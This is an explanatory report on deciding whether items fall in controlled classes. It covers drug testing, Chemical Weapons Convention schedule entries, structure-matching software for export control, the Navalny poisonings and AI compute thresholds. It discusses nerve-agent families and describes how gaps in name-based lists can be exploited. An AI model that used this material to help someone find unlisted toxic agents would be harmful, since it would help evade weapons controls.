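# Deciding whether a chemical, a product or an AI model belongs to a controlled class

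## What it takes to decide that an item belongs to a class

Many laws and treaties control things by description. Parliaments ban every chemical built on a certain structure, export authorities require a licence for every computer chip above a certain performance, and regulators put extra duties on every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such rules cannot list everything they cover, partly because some of it does not exist yet, so someone has to decide whether a particular powder, chip or model fits the description. This decision is usually called a determination or, in customs work, a classification. A wrong one can put a person in prison over a legal powder, or let a weapon ingredient through a port as an ordinary solvent.

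### Named entries and class entries

A named entry on a control list covers one identified item, while a class entry covers everything that meets a description, including items that have no name or that no one has made yet.

Airport security rules in the United States include both class entries and entries for named items. The rule that liquids, gels and aerosols in hand luggage must be in containers of 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) or less, reported by the television station FOX 10 Phoenix, is a class entry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also publishes a list of foods that names peanut butter, maple syrup, ice cream and jam separately, with the same limit. A traveller with peanut butter only has to read the list, but one with a jar of homemade chestnut purée has to work out whether it is a liquid or a gel. The best guide is the reasoning behind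 similar cases. A travel writer told Fox that peanut butter counts because it takes the shape of its container, so a runny purée probably counts too. It is unclear whether a stiff one does, and TSA's *What Can I Bring?* invites travellers to send in questions about items that are not on the list.

An entry that names one chemical is easy to apply, but a chemist can get round it by changing a single atom, which makes a different chemical. An entry that describes a class closes that gap but takes more work to apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, uses both kinds in its three Schedules, the lists of chemicals under special control, and a single entry can cover over two million chemicals. *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a chart by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, shows both kinds. Entry 3A(1) lists only phosgene.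 Entry 1A(1) is a drawing of a molecule with two open positions, one for any of four small carbon groups and the other for a carbon group of one to ten atoms, and it lists the nerve agents sarin and soman only as examples.

### The three steps

To decide whether an item belongs to a class, someone must describe the item, work out what the rule means, and compare the two. In practice these steps overlap, because the rule determines which facts are worth collecting. For example, an Irish tax law defined bread partly by the weight of sugar relative to the weight of flour in the dough, so the sweetness of the finished loaf was irrelevant. Still, any one of the steps can fail even when the other two are done well.

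Description fails when the facts about the item are wrong or missing. A seized powder may hold a trace of a very potent opioid in a large amount of cutting agent, the filler that dealers add. The filler can mask the drug, or the trace can be too small for the instrument to detect, according to *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), a report to the US Congress by its audit office, the Government Accountability Office. The chemist can then report a harmless powder even if the law is clear about that opioid.

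People can misinterpret a class even when they have all the facts about an item. Blue Sky, an American importer, brought in spiral-bound planners with monthly and weekly pages, and neither side disputed what was in them. The importer classified them as calendars, and US customs classified them as "other" stationery. The trade court rejected both answers and, on its own initiative, classified them as diaries. In *Blue Sky The Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States*, Judge Chen (2025) reversed that ruling for the appeal court, because a 2002 decision had already defined a diary as a record of past events, and people use planners for future appointments. He sent the case back to the trade court without saying which heading was correct.

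A numerical limit in a rule leaves less to argue about, but its wording can still be disputed. Irish tax law gave bread a zero rate on condition that fat, sugar and bread improver did not exceed 2% of the weight of the flour. The sugar in Subway's bread came to 10%, and nobody contested the figure. Bookfinders, a company that ran a Subway outlet and was seeking a tax refund, argued that because the law referred to the limit "specified for each ingredient", a loaf stopped being bread only if it exceeded the limits for all of them. In *Bookfinders Ltd v Revenue Commissioners*, Mr Justice O'Donnell (2020) conceded that the company had a point as a matter of grammar, but he ruled that exceeding one limit was enough.

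Even when the item is described correctly and the rule is read correctly, someone can still match them badly. A clerk who searches the chemical weapons Schedules for the names sarin and soman will miss a close relative that fits entry 1A(1) but isn't listed by name. Entry 2B(4) on the OPCW chart covers a broad family of phosphorus chemicals but exempts one, the insecticide fonofos, and a clerk who checks only the structure will wrongly flag it. Matching can also be delayed. Officials at four American state and local laboratories told GAO that federal replies were slow when they needed help to identify an unknown drug or confirm its legal status.

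### Who decides, and with what

Six kinds of people may face the same question, and they have very different amounts of time and knowledge. Most of the times given below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Who decides | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Months, before the first sale | The full recipe or design, and its own test records |
| Exporter | Days or weeks before shipment | The maker's data sheet and the published control list |
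| Border officer | Seconds or minutes | The declaration, the look of the item, perhaps a portable instrument |
| Laboratory | Days or weeks; within 28 days for most evidence at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, its officials told GAO | A sample, laboratory instruments, comparison samples |
| Inspector | The length of a visit | The site, its records and staff, sometimes samples |
| Court | Years | What the parties submit, expert witnesses, earlier judgments |

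A maker's or exporter's own decision about whether an item belongs to a class is called a self-classification, and an authority's written answer to the same question is called a classification ruling. The maker usually knows the most about the item but also has the most to gain from a particular answer. A border officer has no such stake and very little information, but often makes the final decision on the day. At American airports, for example, the TSA officer at the checkpoint makes the final decision, regardless of the published list.

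Courts decide last and rely heavily on what earlier deciders wrote down. In American customs cases, the Federal Circuit, the appeal court in the planner dispute, presumes that customs classified the goods correctly, and the importer has to prove otherwise. Its judges decide for themselves what a tariff term means, but they overturn a finding about whether the goods fit the term only for clear error. An official's quick decision can therefore stand for years unless an importer thinks a challenge is worth the cost.

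### Screening, confirmation and reference standards

Laboratories use two kinds of test to describe an item. A screening test quickly indicates whether the item may be controlled and needs further testing. A confirmatory test is slower, but its result can support a legal decision. One screening test is the colour test, in which an analyst mixes a little of the sample with a reagent and watches for a change of colour. The test is cheap and quick, but many compounds produce the same colour, so it can only suggest a family of drugs, such as the opioids. Paper test strips have a similar weakness, because their active protein sometimes binds to the wrong chemical. Four of the laboratories that GAO consulted are in places that discourage officers from using strips in the field because of safety or reliability concerns.

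All the drug laboratories in the GAO study use gas chromatography with mass spectrometry for confirmation. The gas chromatograph separates the mixture by vaporising the sample and driving it through a column, and each component comes out after a characteristic time. The mass spectrometer turns the molecules into ions, which are electrically charged particles, breaks them into fragments and measures the ratio of mass to charge of each fragment. The resulting pattern of peaks, the mass spectrum, serves as a chemical fingerprint. To identify the substance, the chemist must compare this pattern with that of a reference standard, an authenticated sample of a known substance, and reports an identification if the two agree.

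The method cannot always distinguish isomers, which are chemicals with the same atoms in a different arrangement. This matters a great deal for class entries. For example, para-fluorofentanyl and ortho-fluorofentanyl, both potent opioids, differ only in the position of one fluorine atom, and the method sometimes cannot distinguish them. Partly for such reasons, chemists do not rely on one technique to identify a substance. In the 2009 edition of its rules for seized drugs, which it has since revised, the standards body ASTM sorted techniques into three categories by how well they distinguish substances, and required at least one further technique even after a test from the best category.

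Manufacturers can need up to a few months to produce a reference standard for a new drug, and the standards are expensive enough that some laboratories have to choose which ones to buy. Until the standard arrives, a chemist may detect a new substance without being able to confirm what it is. Portable instruments compare a sample with a stored library of spectra, so they may give an inconclusive result for a new relative of fentanyl that is missing from the library. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which maps a molecule's structure with magnetic fields and radio waves, can work out an unknown structure directly, but it needs a fairly pure sample, an expensive machine and a specialist. The state and local laboratories that GAO visited generally do not have the machine.

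### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good screening test can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 parcels pass through a sorting centre and 100 of them contain a controlled chemical. A test that catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. About 8.7% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

The reason lies in the parcels more than in the test. If p is the share of items that are controlled, s the share of controlled items that the test catches, and f the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags, then

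share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is one in a thousand, even a small f produces far more false alarms than true hits. If officers use the same test only on suspicious parcels, one in ten of which is controlled, 91% of the alarms are right. In the original sorting centre, a clear result is very reliable, because only five of the 98,906 parcels that pass the test are controlled.

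A second, confirmatory test can remove most of these false alarms. Suppose it recognises all 95 controlled parcels among the alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the 999 others. About ten innocent parcels remain, so roughly nine in ten confirmed alarms are correct, which is still a poor basis for a criminal conviction. This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the same harmless chemical causes a false positive in both, the second test removes far fewer errors than calculated, so laboratories do well to choose a confirmatory test that works on a different physical principle.

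### The terms for AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, and the standing instructions that accompany a user's question as part of the wider system around the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of what a model can do. An evaluation is one or more tests meant to show what the model can do. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability, and it can change the result a great deal. In the experiments of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote software around GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its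 score rose in all 72 runs. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as giving a novice real help with a nerve agent, at which a model enters a category with extra duties.

A derivative model is a model or system made from another. The developer may train the original further (fine-tuning), add tools and software around it (scaffolding), or train a second model on its outputs (distillation). In distillation, the original is called the "teacher" and the new model the "student". Some researchers have distilled models using as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

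Existing law and proposed international agreements already define classes of AI models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no existing regulation with an independent technical way to check the figure a developer reports. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting at values from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22 FLOP. Models between those thresholds would be evaluated, partly to track improvements in algorithms that yield more capable models from the same compute.

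A treaty whose annex listed classes of AI models would cover models developed after governments signed it, so nobody could determine a model's status by looking up its name. Someone would have to describe each new model, interpret the annex and decide whether the model fit a listed class, using evidence that the other parties to the treaty would accept.

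## Chemical families in the Chemical Weapons Convention

A company usually knows the structure of a chemical it has made, but it may not know whether the chemical is scheduled, meaning that one of the Convention's three Schedules covers it by name or as a member of a listed family. Because the structure is known, a chemist can normally settle this by reading the Schedules. Customs and licensing officials, who often have no training in chemistry, find it much harder.

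States must regularly declare to the OPCW the scheduled chemicals they produce, use, import and export, and must accept routine inspections. These duties do not apply to unscheduled chemicals, but using one as a weapon is still illegal, because the Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose. Costanzi Research, a website with an annotated table of the Schedules, warns readers not to treat them as a complete list of warfare agents.

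The Schedule a chemical falls in also matters. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no use except as weapons or ingredients for weapons. Chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have legitimate commercial uses, which are on a larger scale for Schedule 3.

### How to read and count a family entry

A family entry defines a class of chemicals by their structure. It describes a fixed core, which chemists call a scaffold, and one or more positions on the core where the attached group of atoms can vary. For each position, the entry gives either a list of permitted groups or a limit on their size. A chemical belongs to the family if it has the core and every variable position holds a permitted group.

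Entry 2B10 (the tenth entry in Schedule 2, in the part for precursors) covers a family of chemicals small enough to count by hand. They are precursors (chemicals used to make others) for one series of nerve agents. Their shared core includes a nitrogen atom with two variable positions, and the entry lists in brackets what each may hold: "Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr". These stand for methyl, which has one carbon atom, ethyl, which has two, and the two forms of propyl, which has three and can attach by its end or its middle.

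Four permitted groups in each of two positions give ten chemicals, four with the same group twice and six with two different groups. Multiplying 4 × 4 gives 16 because it counts each of those six twice. Both positions are on the same nitrogen atom, so methyl and ethyl give the same molecule as ethyl and methyl. With n permitted groups and two interchangeable positions, the number of chemicals is n(n + 1)/2.

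These ten molecules correspond to 84 known chemicals, according to *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023). The count is higher because it includes variants of the molecules, such as salts formed with different acids and versions with heavier isotopes of some atoms. The family also includes variants that nobody has reported yet. Entry 2B11 has the same two positions and the same four groups on a slightly different core, but it exempts two members by name, leaving eight structures.

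Entry 1A01, the family of sarin and soman, also has only two variable positions, but it covers two million chemicals. Nearly all of them are included because the words "incl. cycloalkyl" allow the larger group, of up to ten carbon atoms, to contain rings. Without rings, there would be 879 choices for that group, counting mirror-image forms as one, and four for the other, or about 3,500 chemicals in all.

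Some entries cover an unlimited number of chemicals. Entry 2B4 requires a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom, and it sets no limit on the size of the rest of the molecule. It also excludes all chemicals in Schedule 1, so a chemist has to rule those out first.

### Why a registry number can mislead

Many people who handle chemicals check them against the Schedules by number instead of by structure. The Chemical Abstracts Service gives a CAS number to each substance described in the scientific literature, and the Schedules list these numbers beside the chemicals they name. A number is easier to check than a name because one chemical can have many names. However, variants of one chemical can have different numbers, and a chemical that nobody has described in the literature has none.

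By 2015 this had caused enough doubt about what states should declare that the OPCW's Director-General asked his Scientific Advisory Board for advice. The Board has 25 independent experts, whom he appoints from the member states' nominees. Its answer, the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), covers two kinds of variant and gives mixtures as another reason not to rely on numbers.

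The first kind of variant is the isotope-labelled chemical. Isotopes are forms of the same element whose atoms differ in mass but behave almost identically in reactions. Chemists put a less common isotope into a molecule to trace it, for instance in research on protection against nerve agents. The Director-General's request described two versions of sarin in which deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, replaced some of the ordinary hydrogen. Some people had argued that one belonged in Schedule 2 instead of Schedule 1, and that the other belonged in no Schedule because "methyl" in the entry meant a carbon atom with three ordinary hydrogen atoms.

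The Board rejected this reading. It presumed that labelled agents were as hazardous as ordinary ones, since changing an isotope is the smallest structural change a molecule can undergo. It also noted that about 5% of the molecules in ordinary sulfur mustard contain a less common sulfur isotope. A reading limited to the most common isotopes would therefore exclude part of every normal sample.

The Board feared that under the narrow reading someone could stockpile labelled mustard agents "arguably legitimately". That fear seems overstated, because a toxic chemical held for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it is scheduled. The narrow reading would instead weaken verification, since a state could leave the labelled chemical out of its declarations.

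The second kind of variant is the stereoisomer, which has the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Some stereoisomers are mirror images, like left and right gloves. The Schedules list the incapacitating agent BZ by name and CAS number, without a structural drawing. BZ has two mirror-image forms, each with its own CAS number, so a clerk who searched only for the listed number would miss both. In dogs, one form was at least 20 times as potent as the other. The Board still wanted both under the same entry, because both affect the body and production can yield them together.

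A simpler problem is that a mixture can have its own CAS number, which the Schedules may not list. Past weapons programmes, for example, put a blend of two mustard agents into munitions. Schedule 1 lists both agents with their CAS numbers, but no Schedule lists the blend's number.

The Board recommended classifying a chemical by its parent structure. A chemist ignores any isotope labels and the arrangement of the atoms in space, then compares what remains with the Schedule entry. If the parent is scheduled, every labelled form and every stereoisomer belongs to the same Schedule, regardless of its CAS number or whether it has one. The Board did not write a separate rule for mixtures, but checking each ingredient by its structure would follow from its reasoning.

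CAS numbers are still useful under this rule, since a match with the Schedules is good evidence that a chemical is scheduled, though the lack of a match proves very little. The rule also applies regardless of how dangerous a particular variant is. It therefore controls some weak forms more strictly than their toxicity warrants, but a state can apply it without testing each one.

### Whether states have to follow the advice

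The Board makes non-binding recommendations to the Director-General and the member states. The states amend the Schedules and write the national laws that companies and laboratories must obey. In *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, Board members Timperley, Forman and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom changed its rules partly in response to the Board's advice.

Since April 2017, Britain has licensed Schedule 1 chemicals according to their molecular structure. Isotope-labelled forms, stereoisomers and corresponding salts of these chemicals need a licence even if their CAS numbers are not in the Schedule. In making this change, the government relied partly on scientists at its defence laboratory at Porton Down, legal advice and a consultation with those affected.

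The broader rule would have caught some harmless activities, so the government added limited exemptions. They cover kits that diagnose paralytic shellfish poisoning, which contain the Schedule 1 toxin saxitoxin, and some cancer treatments, which contain very small amounts of versions of Schedule 1 chemicals. They also cover contaminated clothing and environmental samples that may contain traces. A regulator who switches from listing chemicals by number to defining them by structure will probably need similar exemptions, because a list of numbers leaves out many harmless cases by accident.

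Britain is the article's only example out of 193 member states, so the article shows that the advice can change national law but not that it usually does. The Board had advised earlier that states should treat salts of Schedule 1 chemicals as scheduled. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that regulators who follow the Schedules' text strictly may decide otherwise. Two countries can therefore disagree about whether the same chemical needs a licence.

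The Board later softened its wording on CAS numbers. In 2016 it wrote that nobody should use them to determine whether a chemical is in a Schedule. In its report for the Convention's 2018 review conference, it wrote that they "are not the only means" of doing so. It kept its recommendation that labelled forms and stereoisomers be classified with the parent chemical.

### The OPCW's list of known members

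For people who cannot read chemical structures, the OPCW has listed as many members of the families as it can. The 2022 edition of its Handbook on Chemicals contains 2,143 scheduled chemicals. Its larger online *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* contains up to 35,849, including everything in the Handbook and every scheduled chemical that had received a CAS number by 2021. Where the information is available, an entry gives the structure, molecular formula, trade names and other synonyms, and the HS code, which traders use to declare goods to customs. A customs officer can therefore find a chemical that the Schedules cover only as a member of a family, without understanding how the family is defined.

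The OPCW states that the database cannot be exhaustive because of the nature of the families. The whole database is less than 2% as large as entry 1A01 alone. This matters less for everyday trade, because most of the two million chemicals in that entry exist only on paper and a commercial shipment is far more likely to contain one that somebody has already registered. The database is weakest for new chemicals, because the OPCW can add a chemical only after someone reports or declares it, and editions can be years apart (the 2022 edition replaced one from 2019). An officer who finds no match therefore cannot conclude that the chemical is unscheduled.

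### Software that compares structures

A computer can test whether a chemical belongs to a family without a list of the family's members. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, 2020) proposed such a tool for export control. Cheminformatics is the use of computers to organise and compare chemical information. Companies already sold similar software for controlled drugs. The tool first needed the wording of the control lists turned into structures that software can read. *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues, 2020) did this for three sets of lists, including the Schedules.

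The result was a prototype called the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool, or NCCT, which runs on Instant JChem, a commercial program for databases of chemical structures. A search has four steps:

1. The user enters a chemical name, a CAS number or a structural identifier, which is a line of text that encodes the structure. A user who knows chemistry can draw the molecule instead.
2. The program converts the entry into a structure.
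3. It standardises the structure, so that variants of one chemical count as the same.
4. It compares the result with the structures in its database, which include the general structures of the families, and shows how many entries match in each control list.

The search takes a few seconds. When Costanzi and colleagues entered a precursor of the nerve agent VX, the tool found it in three lists. Two of them name the chemical, but the third, the Schedules, covers it only through entry 2B10, which contains no names or CAS numbers for an officer to look up.

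A Canadian emergency response team was the first outside group to try the tool, in a simulated chemical incident at an international exercise in 2022. *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* (2022), by the Stimson Center, the American research institute that led the project, describes this test. The Center also tested the tool with the Canada Border Services Agency.

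The tests showed that the prototype was not ready for officers at the border. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) reports that it could match a chemical quickly "under the right circumstances", but gives no success rate. The tool could not pick the chemical's name out of a customs declaration that also gave quantities and packaging, and users could not submit several chemicals at once. They had to install the program and the database on a single computer, and they found the interface difficult.

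The most serious weakness was in the second step, where the program could not convert some names and CAS numbers into structures. Testers had to search other databases for an identifier that it would accept. For example, the program could convert neither the name nor the CAS number of an isotope-labelled form of the VX precursor. When given structural identifiers, it found the same three lists as for the ordinary form. The comparison of structures worked as the Board's rule requires, but an officer with only the name or number would not have reached that step. A failed conversion is also dangerous if a hurried user takes it to mean that the chemical is not controlled.

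Costanzi and colleagues propose putting structural identifiers on safety data sheets, the hazard documents that many countries require chemical suppliers to provide. An officer could then copy the identifier into the tool. They also want the database protected from tampering and the searches kept confidential.

The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) reports that the project then tried the prototype on information from randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations and used the results to plan a web version. Customs and trade-control officials from 13 countries were among the participants at two workshops that year. Many participants said that national customs offices would benefit from such tools but needed them to be affordable. Participants also wanted tools that work offline and check documents as soon as shippers submit them.

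Costanzi has since built a successor, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists, which American University has released as a free web application. It uses its own engine to turn names into structures, so it doesn't depend on the commercial program whose conversions failed. It checks the Schedules and two other major sets of controls, the Australia Group's precursor list and the chemical section of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. Because it is free, it meets the workshops' concern about cost, but it is of little help at a border post without an internet connection. The university's announcement gives no test results, so it is unclear how often the new engine fails on the names that officers see in practice.

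### Names or families for export officers

The Australia Group is an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union whose members agree on common export controls against chemical and biological weapons. In 2023 its list of chemical weapon precursors had 89 entries, each giving the name and CAS number of one chemical. Some members helped write the family entries in the Schedules, so their preference for named entries in this list needs explanation.

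Costanzi and colleagues attribute the difference to who uses each list. Export control officers typically know little chemistry, have little time and have to keep trade moving, whereas OPCW inspectors, who use the Schedules, can interpret a family of chemicals. An officer with only a name or a CAS number could hardly tell whether a chemical belongs to the family in entry 2B10.

They nevertheless argue that the Group should adopt families for some of its entries. A list of names leaves gaps that a determined buyer can look for, and a chemical that nobody has reported has no CAS number to list. Listing chemicals by name is also laborious, whereas a single family entry would cover many of them. After the Convention's members added new families of nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the Group added 24 precursors one by one. The Group is small and like-minded, so it can amend its list more easily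 than the Convention's members can amend the Schedules.

Better software would weaken the objection that officers cannot tell whether a chemical belongs to a family, but it would not make the entries any narrower. Many precursors have ordinary commercial uses, and an overly broad family would require licences for low-risk chemicals and delay harmless shipments. Costanzi and colleagues accept this and suggest a pilot with a group of precursors that have no significant commercial use and that laboratories typically buy in small quantities for research. This seems a sensible place to start, since false alarms about these chemicals would do little harm.

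A family entry can also include the names of individual chemicals. Entry 1A01 gives sarin and soman as examples, and the Group could likewise list a family's known members under its description. Officers would then look up a name in ordinary cases and use software or ask a chemist for the rest. Neither kind of entry helps if the declaration is false, because the officer then looks up the wrong chemical, and identifying what is in the drum requires laboratory analysis of a sample.

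## The nerve agent used on Alexei Navalny in 2020

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia to Moscow. A medical aircraft took him to Berlin two days later, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden each reported a nerve agent of the Novichok type. Laboratories working for the OPCW found much the same kind of substance and found that no Schedule covered it, although the Convention's members had added agents of this kind to Schedule 1 nine months before the poisoning.

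### How the new entries reached Schedule 1

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that was not in the Schedules. An OPCW team took its own samples, and several OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed the structure that Britain had reported. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a history by Kelle, a former OPCW official, points out that the OPCW identified the chemical by its structure and never called it a Novichok. The word does not appear in the Schedules either, so calling a substance a Novichok does not establish whether it is scheduled.

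That June the same agent poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death, according to Rampling, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had very little information when the Director-General asked it about new nerve agents in 2018. Publications disagreed about the structures, and many of the proposed molecules had no CAS number. In one of the few experimental studies, from 2016, scientists at a designated laboratory made a small amount of a related chemical and published its mass spectrum. That chemical already fell under the broad entry 2B4 in Schedule 2, so the old Schedules covered part of the group, under lighter rules.

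OPCW members agreed to change the list 20 months after the Salisbury attack. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed changes in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own in November. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, approved the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The Council voted down Russia's proposal, largely because OPCW staff judged that one of its five parts did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Any member can object to such a decision within 90 days. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia revised its text, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019.

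The new entries, 1A13 to 1A16, took effect in June 2020. Entry 1A14 describes a family of chemicals, while entry 1A15 names a single one.

### The samples from Berlin

Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance on 4 September 2020. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) states that the team could collect only blood and urine from Navalny and that German officials gave it no other information. In Salisbury, by contrast, the OPCW had also taken environmental samples and had a British result to check.

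On 6 September the team went to the intensive care unit of the Charité hospital and checked the patient's identity against a photo ID. Hospital staff drew the samples while the team watched continuously. The OPCW kept the samples in its custody on the way to its own laboratory. After a further German request on 11 September, that laboratory sent them to two designated laboratories.

The chain of custody is a record of who held the samples, which investigators can show to a government that suspects a swap. It starts when the patient's blood is drawn, so it does not cover the 17 days before that.

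### Identifying an agent from blood and urine

Nerve agents block cholinesterase, an enzyme the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles. The agent itself usually disappears from the blood quickly, so a laboratory that receives samples weeks later looks for biomarkers, the traces the agent leaves behind. Two especially useful biomarkers are the part of the agent that stays bonded to enzyme molecules in the blood, often for weeks, and the breakdown products that the body passes in urine.

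To find the bonded part, chemists isolate the enzyme, cut it into short pieces and weigh the pieces in a mass spectrometer. A piece with something attached is heavier than normal by the mass of the attachment. Chemists then break that piece up further to learn what the attachment is made of.

The agent loses part of its molecule when it bonds to the enzyme, so only a fragment stays attached. That fragment can then lose another part over time. After that, the fragments left by sarin and soman are identical, and a chemist cannot tell from the enzyme alone which agent the victim was exposed to. Their breakdown products in urine do differ, which is one reason to take both kinds of sample.

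The OPCW's criteria for identifying a chemical require consistent results from at least two different techniques. The laboratory must also compare its measurements with reference data, either from the OPCW's database or from a reference standard that it measures under the same conditions. It also tests clean material of the same type as the sample, to rule out contamination in its own equipment.

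There may be no reference data for a new agent. The laboratory can then work out a likely structure from the masses of the fragments, make a very small amount of the candidate chemical and add it to clean blood. If this produces the same biomarkers found in the victim's sample, the candidate is probably right. If the laboratory cannot make the candidate, it may only be able to report that the agent resembles known ones.

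Showing that an agent belongs to a family entry is harder than showing that it does not, because a chemist has to know what occupies every variable position, and a fragment of the agent may have lost one of them. A single group that the entry does not permit is enough to exclude the agent, provided that the group came from the agent and did not form in the body. A laboratory could therefore be certain that an agent is unlisted before it knows the whole structure.

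### The finding and the Russian response

The two laboratories found that a cholinesterase inhibitor had poisoned Navalny. Its biomarkers had "similar structural characteristics" to the chemicals in entries 1A14 and 1A15, but the inhibitor itself was not listed in any Schedule. Kelle describes the agent as combining features of several newly listed chemicals. That goes a little further than the OPCW's published wording, which compares only the biomarkers with the listed chemicals.

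The OPCW described the biomarkers in a classified report, which it sent to Germany on 5 October. At Germany's request, it published a one-page summary the next day. The summary does not identify the laboratories, their techniques or the agent's structure. Keeping the structure secret makes sense because publishing it would show other poisoners which unlisted chemical works, but the secrecy also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the agent falls outside entry 1A14.

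Russia rejected the finding. Doctors in Omsk, where Navalny spent his first two days in hospital, said their tests had found no cholinesterase inhibitors. Russian officials complained that Germany would not hand over its data, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov suggested in November 2020 that the poison could have entered Navalny's body in Germany or on the aircraft taking him there. Russia still objects to the secrecy, and the state news agency TASS has carried a complaint that Western accusations rest on "allegedly classified information".

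The complaint about secrecy is partly fair, but it is not enough to discount the result. The OPCW controlled the samples, and its laboratories and three national ones identified the same type of agent. Navalny's doctors in Berlin also described severe inhibition of his cholinesterase in a case report in *The Lancet*. Lavrov's suggestion relies on the period that the chain of custody does not cover, but Navalny fell ill in Russia, before any German doctor saw him. According to *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026), the European Union was still waiting for a credible Russian answer in March 2026.

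### What depended on the Schedules

The agent in Navalny's blood was not in Schedule 1, so the schedule's rules did not apply to it. A member of the Convention that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, even for research into protection, must declare the work and accept inspections. It may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may transfer them only to other members for a few permitted purposes. Before the new Schedule 1 entries took effect, OPCW staff sent members guidance on what to declare, depending on whether they had a declared Schedule 1 facility and whether they worked with the new chemicals there.

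Listing also helps laboratories. The Board had recommended adding data on the new agents to the OPCW's Central Analytical Database of validated reference data. Kelle cites Council decisions from March 2021 and March 2022 for these additions, both too late for the Navalny analysis. A state can still ask for help with an unlisted chemical. According to a press release about the Navalny mission (OPCW, 2020), technical assistance under the Convention includes evaluating unscheduled chemicals.

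The Convention bans chemical weapons whether or not the chemical is listed in its Schedules. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, research or protection, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Whoever poisoned Navalny therefore used a chemical weapon, even though the agent did not fit entry 1A14.

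A state must also declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has, whether or not the chemicals are scheduled. This duty is much harder to check than the duties attached to the Schedules. An inspector can check a chemical's structure against the Schedules, but only the holder knows for certain what a small quantity of an unlisted chemical is for. Routine industrial inspections do little to uncover a secret laboratory, so outsiders may have no evidence of an unlisted weapon until someone is poisoned with it.

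Kelle sees the case as showing the limits of lists for a ban this broad. He recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document. Extending the entries again would cover the 2020 agent, if members could agree to describe it publicly, but it would do little about future agents, especially any designed to fall outside the new entries.

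### Epibatidine and Navalny's death in 2024

Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison frogs. Epibatidine is unrelated to the nerve agent families and is not in the Schedules, which include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The governments accused Russia of breaching the Convention without needing to match epibatidine to any entry.

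The *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (FCDO, 2026) makes three claims with different degrees of support. The governments say that laboratory analysis "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine. They call poisoning only "highly likely" as the cause of death, because that conclusion also depends on the reported symptoms and the substance's toxicity. They attribute the act to Russia because Navalny was in a Russian prison, which gave the state the means, motive and opportunity.

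Identifying epibatidine may have been easier than identifying the nerve agent used in 2020. Epibatidine is a single known molecule that laboratories have made since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, so a reference standard should be obtainable. It also seems to pass through the human body almost unchanged, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*, a Russian-language news report. If so, chemists could look for the toxin itself instead of reconstructing it from fragments.

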